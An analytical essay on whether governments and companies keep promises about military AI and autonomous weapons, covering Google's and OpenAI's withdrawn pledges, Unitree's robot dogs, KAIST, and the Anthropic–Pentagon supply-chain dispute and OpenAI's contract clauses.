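The British assurance depended on the definition of "autonomous". British military doctrine published in 2017 used the word only for a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action accordingly. Machines that followed preset rules, however complicated, were only "automated". The Royal Navy has long used the Phalanx gun, which is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms but was only an automated weapon under the British definition, because it cannot understand higher-level intent.

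Ministers could thus give the assurance truthfully, and without meaning to mislead anybody, while the navy operated a weapon that the United States would call autonomous. The doctrine was meant to separate machines that think from machines that follow rules, which is a sensible distinction in other settings. As a limit on weapons, though, it excluded almost nothing that anyone could build at the time. Even a drone that hunted for tanks and attacked them without human approval would have been permitted, provided it followed its programming.

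In 2018 a House of Lords committee urged the government to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with other countries', and the government declined. It later moved away from that definition, and its 2022 policy on military AI said instead that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This requirement covers far more weapons, but it is about as vague as the American standard. In 2023 another Lords committee criticised the government for having no official definition of an autonomous weapon.

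### Declarations between governments

In November 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the declaration, governments should have senior officials oversee risky military uses of AI, test systems for well-defined purposes, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration is not legally binding, has no inspectors and prohibits no weapon. China and Russia did not join.

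The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is probably most useful to governments that have no policy and want a model, which is how Horowitz describes it. A state that endorses it can ask its generals what they have done about each item on the list. It is weak as a promise to outsiders, and its history shows how easily such a text can lose its most specific part. The first version, from February 2023, said that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed in November left this out.

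A narrower form of the nuclear commitment returned a year later, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American pledge of 2022 had covered every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The Lima statement mentions only the decision itself, so a president could rely entirely on AI analysis of early-warning data without contradicting it.

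The five conditions apply to these promises as follows.

| | Directive 3000.09 | British assurance | Political Declaration | US-China statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise? | On procedure, but not on judgment | Only to readers who knew the definition | No, mostly general aims | Names one decision, but does not define control |
| Observable? | The text is public, the reviews are secret | Hardly, since no test shows that a machine understands intent | Published policies are, weapons are not | No |
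| Within the promiser's control? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each state's own forces | Yes, for each state's own forces |
| Costly to break? | Possibly for officials' careers | Some embarrassment in Parliament | Some diplomatic embarrassment | Possibly catastrophic, but because of the act rather than the broken promise |
| Hard to withdraw? | No, the Pentagon can replace it | No, ministers could change the wording | No | No, and Biden left office two months later |

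By these tests the US-China statement is among the weakest of the four, but its central promise is probably the easiest to believe because, as with the American pledge of 2022, keeping it is in each side's own interest. Both presidents gave up almost nothing by making the statement, but each learned that the other was willing to share this view in public, which two rivals could not take for granted.

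A government's interests might diverge from the promise if it feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders within minutes. It might then want a system that retaliates automatically, and might also want to keep that system secret. Nothing agreed in Lima would help the other side discover it.

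## Do companies keep pledges not to build or arm weapons?

Since 2018, several technology companies have promised not to make or arm weapons, and one university has made a similar promise. These pledges go further than those of a government that owns autonomous weapons, which can promise only to use them carefully. None of these companies, nor the university, invited inspectors, so outsiders have had to track the pledges using edited web pages, television footage and purchase records.

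### Google's promise after Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google decided not to renew the contract. It published its AI principles days after confirming that decision, according to the Associated Press.

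Google promised in its AI principles not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google's pledge was more precise than most such promises, but it did not clearly rule out Project Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage does not injure anyone itself, but an officer may use the labels to choose a target, and people can disagree about whether that "directly" facilitates injury. Google also said it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom one, which left room for selling ordinary computing services to the military. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud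 contract worth up to $9 billion.

Google removed the list of excluded uses, which included weapons, from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. When Bloomberg's reporters asked about the change, a spokesperson sent them a blog post published the same day (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (The Star, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*). A single weapons contract would have broken the old promise but would not break the new one, because almost any weapons programme has some oversight.

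Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in the blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that "supports national security", according to Fortune (2025). This argument is serious because if the best American companies refuse military work, American forces may have to fight with worse software, which could endanger civilians as well as soldiers. The argument was weaker in 2018, when AI could do much less, so a company that meant its pledge could sincerely have changed its mind.

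In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, with similar awards to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December it made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff. Google's 2018 principles would probably have allowed this kind of office assistant. The July contract is harder to judge because the Pentagon described the work only in broad terms.

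Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. It probably affected Google more than it affected the Pentagon, since Palantir took up Project Maven (Fortune, 2024).

### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's pledge was a rule for its customers. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then deleted the reference to military and warfare, but still told customers not to harm people or "develop or use weapons".

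OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted its ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare". Its changelog described the revision as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that few people noticed the deletion until The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

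OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. When reporters asked about the policy change, a spokesperson said it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed this work, according to Army Technology. That is a fair complaint about a very broad ban, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed the exceptions, as Google had done in 2018.

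Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that changing the wording of OpenAI's policy from "military" to "weapons" left the company room to support military operations that did not directly involve developing weapons. A model that plans supply convoys or summarises intelligence is not a weapon under most interpretations, although an army may be unable to fight without such work.

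OpenAI's old ban on military use may not have restrained much either. In 2023 the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's own site suggested that US military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI could also waive the policy for any customer.

In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve defences against drones. OpenAI could reasonably say that shooting down drones protects people, but a customer who read its ban on weapons literally would not have expected the partnership. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating their limits in contracts with the Pentagon.

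### The robot makers' open letter

In October 2022, the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which ANYbotics still hosts. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said the signers were worried about individuals who had fixed weapons to robots they had bought, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

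The signers promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots and not to "support others to do so". They also promised to review customers' intended uses carefully, but only "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

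The signers called on everyone in robotics to pledge not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the arming of such robots, but their own promise leaves out "enable". A company that sells a robot to a stranger who later mounts a rifle on it has enabled the arming, but has arguably not supported it.

The letter Unitree signed did not mention resale, though the company had reason to know about this gap. Two months earlier, Russian media had shown what looked like its Go1 robot dog carrying a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. Unitree blamed resellers and said that its products were for civilian use and that it could not trace the robot, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

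### The armed robot dogs in China

Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during exercises with Cambodia in May 2024. A picture in the Chinese state outlet Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) showed the machine leading an assault into a building. Unitree's brand name was clearly visible on its side, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*.

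Unitree replied that it does not sell to China's military, and no outsider has established how the army got the robot, NZ Herald reported. It is fairly certain that Unitree made the robot, but it is unclear who sold it.

In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of a Unitree Go2 robot dog firing an automatic rifle. That July a vocational college in Chongqing showed two Unitree robot dogs, one armed with a rifle and the other with a rocket launcher. Kharon, which sells data on business risks, described both cases. By 2026 the army had fielded modified Go2s in all the major formations of its Western Theatre Command, which faces India, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*.

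Some reports may attribute other companies' machines to Unitree. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) linked Unitree's new AS2-W to an armed "robot wolf" seen in drills. But Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the Robot Wolves the army used in mock beach landings in October 2025 came from a different Chinese company.

The best evidence in Unitree's favour is that US Marines attached a rocket launcher to one of its Go1 robots and tested it in autumn 2023. Nobody supposes that Unitree helped them, so a weapon on a Unitree robot does not prove that the company cooperated. An army can buy a Go2 as easily as a hobbyist can, and the cheapest one costs $1,600.

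A few robots might come from a shop, but equipping units across a whole theatre command without the maker noticing would be harder. Kharon used Chinese purchase records to identify universities as a likely route to the military. At least eight of the universities that bought from Unitree held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that it wanted its Unitree purchase for "weapon science and technology". The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which wants restrictions on Unitree, also named North University of China and Beihang University as customers involved in weapons research.

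The December 2022 purchase came two months after Unitree promised to review customers' intended uses. Weapons research does not necessarily involve arming the robot, and the university may have bought it through a dealer. Still, a careful review should at least have raised questions about a customer that described the project this way in its own paperwork.

Reviewing first buyers would not have been expensive. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to Martina. If a review took half an hour for each robot, five full-time employees could do the roughly 9,000 hours of work a year. But a review would not reveal what the second buyer intended to do with the robot.

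Unitree has not answered detailed questions from Kharon or Reuters. Its silence is hard to interpret, because in March 2025 China restricted what people may publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the Chinese army's use of its robots, it could not legally disclose that information. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing reflects what the US government believes about the company, but does not show how the Chinese army got the robots.

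Public evidence does not prove that Unitree armed a robot or sold one to the army, so it does not prove that the company broke the main part of its pledge. It does suggest that Unitree did little to keep the part about customers. Tracing suppliers may become harder still. In September 2026, Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese military notices, studies and other records for Reuters but could not determine which companies, if any, had won two military tenders for humanoid robots.

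### A pledge that appears to have held

Boston Dynamics has a much better record. It developed its early BigDog robot as a possible pack animal for the US Army, but according to AOL it has always avoided arming its machines. It kept to this through two changes of owner, when Google sold it to SoftBank in 2017 and when Hyundai bought it in 2020.

The evidence on whether Boston Dynamics has kept its pledge comes from press coverage rather than an audit, but many people watch for armed robot dogs, and photographs of an armed Spot in military service would spread quickly. The pledge is also easier for Boston Dynamics to keep than for Unitree. Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert, said in May 2024 that there were about 1,500 Spots. Each costs about $75,000, so buyers the company doesn't know rarely purchase one on impulse.

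Boston Dynamics also has a commercial reason to keep its pledge. Playter said in 2022 that society would accept such robots only if the public could trust them. The company hopes to sell machines to factories and power stations, and it could lose more from one armed Spot than it would gain from an army's order.

Armies can turn to suppliers that did not sign the letter. One of these, the American company Ghost Robotics, sells robot dogs to the US military, and arms manufacturers have fitted guns to some of them. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots. This policy is less reassuring than the letter, but it is candid and the company can keep to it.

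### KAIST and the 2018 weapons pledge

Academics obtained one of the quickest assurances on record from KAIST, a leading South Korean university. In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that made cluster munitions. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

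The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that assurance almost at once, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. They could impose a penalty without a court or a government, which the public usually cannot do. A boycott would immediately hurt a university that depends on visitors and joint papers.

But the boycotters gained no right to inspect the centre. KAIST had planned research on recognising and tracking objects, which could be used in weapons with or without an operator. No outside audit of its later projects has become public. Shin left office in 2021, and a successor might not feel bound by his personal assurance. The episode shows that a boycott can extract a promise quickly, but it does not show whether KAIST kept that promise.

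Three months after the boycott, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals signed at first, including Elon Musk, Google DeepMind and its co-founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

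The pledge has no inspectors, reporting duty or penalty, and nobody appears to have checked systematically whether signatories have kept it. Checking would be difficult because individual signatories change jobs and some companies make general-purpose software that may end up in a weapon. Anyone checking would also have to decide whether missile defences with an operator on the loop count as lethal autonomous weapons.

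Hassabis signed the pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018, and in 2025 he co-wrote the post that explained Google's new principles. The two are compatible, because a company can work on many kinds of weapon without building autonomous ones. But the 2025 principles do not mention the pledge, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind still considers itself bound by it.

### A base rate from the White House commitments

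These cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word, because broken pledges are more likely to make the news than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the whole group of 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and rewarding people who report flaws, but none was about building weapons.

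The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two of them scored each company independently, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%) and settled the rest with their co-authors. On each question, a company got one point if its documents showed it had taken the step in question, and zero otherwise.

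The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The 53% reflects what companies published, not the chance that a company keeps a promise. It may understate how well companies kept their commitments, because a company that did the work but published nothing scored zero, and most of the commitments did not require publication. It may also overstate this, because the researchers took companies' documents at face value and gave credit for good steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

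Some points were also very easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or images still got full marks on the four questions about labelling AI-generated audio and images, where the average score was 92%. Without those questions, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Wang and colleagues could not tell how much of this conduct the commitments had caused, since many companies would have tested their models anyway. For weapons pledges, their result is most useful as a warning against assuming that companies that sign will comply. These prominent companies had made public promises to the White House, yet they could document only about half of what the researchers looked for. Evidence about military work is likely to be scarcer, because the customer may forbid a company to publish it.

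### Why companies abandon pledges or fail to keep them

Resale is the simplest reason these pledges fail. A company controls its first sale, but a dealer or a university can then pass the product on to someone else. To keep a promise about how its products are used, a manufacturer has to track them after the sale or build in something that prevents the forbidden use.

Competition makes these pledges harder to keep. Fortune (2025) reported that Hassabis and Manyika described a "global competition" for AI leadership when they explained Google's policy change. If a company refuses military work, a rival may do it instead, as happened with Project Maven. The company then loses the revenue, and the weapon it wanted to prevent still gets built.

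A changed view of national duty is hard to separate from self-interest, because the same decision often serves both. In 2018 many Google employees thought the company should refuse to work for the Pentagon on ethical grounds. In 2025 its leaders presented helping democratic governments as the ethical choice. They may well have believed this, but the market for military AI had also grown a great deal by then.

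Chinese companies may have less choice about keeping such pledges. Kharon cited a government document saying that emergency state funding had brought Unitree "back to life" in 2017. A company that owes its survival to the state would find it hard to refuse the state's army, even if it had signed a pledge. According to Martina, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had also written in a 2016 thesis that the research might have defence uses.

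Changes in leadership or ownership do not reliably explain whether companies keep their pledges. Pichai ran Google both when it made its pledge and when it withdrew it, while Boston Dynamics kept its robots unarmed under three successive owners. OpenAI deleted its ban less than two months after replacing most of its board, but no public evidence links the two events.

### Breaking a promise and withdrawing it

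A company breaks a pledge if it does what it promised not to do while the pledge still stands, and withdraws the pledge if it openly says that it no longer applies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, treated Google's change as a breach in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), whose full headline includes the words "breaking promise". That seems too strong. Google set no end date for its pledge in 2018, but it did announce a "willingness to adapt", and no public evidence shows that it built a weapon before February 2025.

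The distinction may mean little to an engineer who stayed at Google because of the pledge. It matters more to everyone else, because after an open withdrawal they at least know the pledge no longer applies. An army officer, an investor or a member of Congress who read Google's principles in March 2025 would not have been misled about weapons.

OpenAI's deletion falls between the two. The new policy was public, but only someone who remembered the old one would have noticed the deletion. Unitree has neither withdrawn its pledge nor admitted to breaking it, so people have to study Chinese military videos to find out whether it still applies.

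Google and OpenAI gave no advance notice when they changed their pledges. Google explained its change on the day it took effect, and OpenAI explained its own only after journalists asked. Either company could have promised at the outset to announce any change a year ahead, which would have been easy while it still meant to keep the pledge. Employees could then have objected or left, and legislators could have asked questions, before the company signed its first weapons contract.

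## Can a contract hold a military to a developer's limits?

A company can drop a public pledge whenever it likes, as Google and OpenAI did. A limit in a signed contract should be firmer, because it also binds the customer and disputes over it can go to court. But the customer has to agree to it. In early 2026 the Pentagon refused two limits that Anthropic insisted on, and OpenAI signed a contract with limits the Pentagon accepted.

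### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. For a long time the Pentagon did not seem troubled by these prohibitions. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

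In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a lawful-use clause, which would let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. The company defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The second argument was easier for the government to resent, because a supplier is well placed to judge whether its product works but has no special authority to decide what surveillance law should permit.

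On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, the officials negotiating with Anthropic had little room to grant exceptions.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to March. Two possible misunderstandings made the negotiations harder. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a demand for a role in military decisions.

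The other episode followed the US operation of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the question gave serious reason to fear that Anthropic might shut off its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

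Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national-security systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

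Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract drafts and wrote that "we are very close here". No deal followed. The Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes and challenges to one of them must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

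### Two statutes, two rulings

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise "manipulate" |
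| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The government won 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which officials had linked to the company's criticism in the press.

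Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand and misused the 2010 statute. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

Government lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

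A month later the government won in the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly to control skilfully, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

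The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depended on what the company did, whatever its motive. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and those limits had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic trains every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

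The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. In the case Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial model, which had stricter limits than the government one. Anthropic helped to fix the problem when it found out. But the majority has a good point about new versions, because a general can't infer how next year's model will behave from a guarantee that today's will not change.

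Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" should mean something subversive and deceptive, like the terms beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A company that openly writes a limit into a contract and enforces it is neither subversive nor deceptive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online summary of the case, reverses her view by stating that she argued Anthropic did meet the definition.

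Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", which helps the government.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree on speech, despite considering the same events. In a passage quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin noted that the Pentagon had imposed no penalty during the two years the same restrictions were in force, and acted only once the dispute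 became public.

The refusal and the publicity happened at the same time, so timing alone cannot show which caused the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view that it was the refusal, because it tied the penalty to the contract term two days before Amodei refused publicly. But the refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude much better than it explains why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. Lin had to rule on that wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Henderson did not decide the speech question.

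On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Congress may also step in. A defence bill pending in July contained language against designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026).

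If the majority's reading stands, it will give suppliers an awkward incentive not to make their usage limits enforceable. A limit that a supplier cannot enforce does not stop the military from doing anything, but the better the supplier can enforce the limit, the more easily the Pentagon can call it a risk.

### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), so outsiders can compare the promise with the legal text.

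The contract starts by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The military decides what its operations require, and the published text does not name the protocols. This is the lawful-use clause that Hegseth had ordered, with some qualifications that depend mostly on the Pentagon's own decisions.

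The next sentence provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons". If a model ranks targets and an officer approves one, the model has not directed anything independently. It is less clear whether it has done so if it passes its ranking to another program, which then gives the order to fire. The published text doesn't define "autonomous weapons" either, though the Pentagon would presumably use its own definition.

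The limit applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon was already bound by any such requirement, so the limit prohibits nothing new, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop.

The best argument available to OpenAI is probably that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" itself requires human control, so the limit always applies. But the company would then have promised only what the directive already requires, and the Pentagon would still decide what is appropriate.

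So the condition restates the Pentagon's existing rules on human control, but makes breaking them while using OpenAI's model a breach of contract. This gives OpenAI a right to object that it would not otherwise have. Another sentence does the same for the directive's testing requirements. The condition has some value, but much less than the red line suggests.

The table applies the different limits to three hypothetical uses.

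| Use of the model | Anthropic's restriction | OpenAI's red line | OpenAI's published clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests targets, and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It directs drones that find and attack soldiers by themselves, with senior officials' approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless a rule requires human control |
| It directs a ship's guns against incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Unclear, since the targets are not people | Forbidden, if read literally | Allowed, unless a rule requires human control |

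The last row shows that people could disagree about whether Anthropic's restriction on "lethal autonomous warfare" covered defensive weapons. The Pentagon could reasonably have wanted a definition before a crew had to rely on Claude.

OpenAI says its contract gives better guarantees than Anthropic's did because it does not rely on wording alone. The company runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and has security-cleared staff working with the military. Those arrangements may well restrain the Pentagon more than the contract's wording does. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

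### Can the Pentagon loosen the rules after signing?

The weapons limit depends on existing rules, so it matters whether those rules can change. OpenAI says changes to them would not affect its contract, which requires its systems to be used in line with the laws and policies in force at signing. Three months later, Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

The published text supports OpenAI only in part. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in the sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control. A Pentagon lawyer would say that "requires" means "requires at the time the military uses the model", so loosening the directive would also loosen the contract. OpenAI published only the language it considered relevant, and another part of the contract may settle the matter in its favour.

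Suppose that the contract really does freeze the old rules. Two legal doctrines could still help the government escape.

Under the doctrine of supervening illegality, a party is generally excused from doing what a contract requires if a new law makes it illegal. For example, a company that has promised to export a machine need not do so after Congress bans the export. The doctrine would not help the Pentagon much if it merely relaxed its directive. A policy that permits autonomous attacks does not require anyone to use OpenAI's model for them, so the Pentagon could obey both the policy and the contract by using a different model. The Pentagon would have a much stronger excuse if Congress banned suppliers' limits in military contracts.

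The sovereign acts doctrine applies only to governments, which both sign contracts and make laws. A government normally owes no damages when a general measure it passes for the public's benefit happens to interfere with one of its own contracts. In the classic example, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of surplus silk from the Army lost money because the government's railway administration stopped carrying silk by freight and the price fell before the silk arrived. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the Army as seller was not responsible for what the government did as a public authority.

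The government does not always win such cases. In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to firms that took over failing savings banks, and Congress then abolished that treatment. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise. A directive rewritten mainly to free the Pentagon from suppliers' limits would look more like the savings-bank law than the silk embargo.

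Even in *Winstar*, the government remained free to change the law as long as it paid damages. Courts that hear contract claims against the US government usually award money and rarely order it to do what it promised. OpenAI would struggle to prove a loss from a strike that broke the limit, since the Pentagon would have paid for the model's use as usual. The people the limit was meant to protect are not parties to the contract and probably could not sue under it.

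OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible if only Pentagon policy changes and the unpublished text supports the claim, but weak if Congress passes a new law. The Pentagon may not need a legal doctrine to change the limits, because it can ask for different wording when the contract comes up for renewal, and OpenAI can agree.

### The wording on surveillance

The first version of OpenAI's contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws. This clause had the same weakness as the weapons clause. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a stronger ban. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", which includes tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

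The addition names a specific practice, so a reader can tell whether a given programme breaks the rule. It also addresses part of Anthropic's worry that surveillance could outgrow the laws meant to restrain it. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is among the most precise OpenAI has described, because an inspector only needs to find out who the users are to check it.

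Two loopholes remain. The new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. The ban also covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. Anthropic had warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and this wording would not prevent that.

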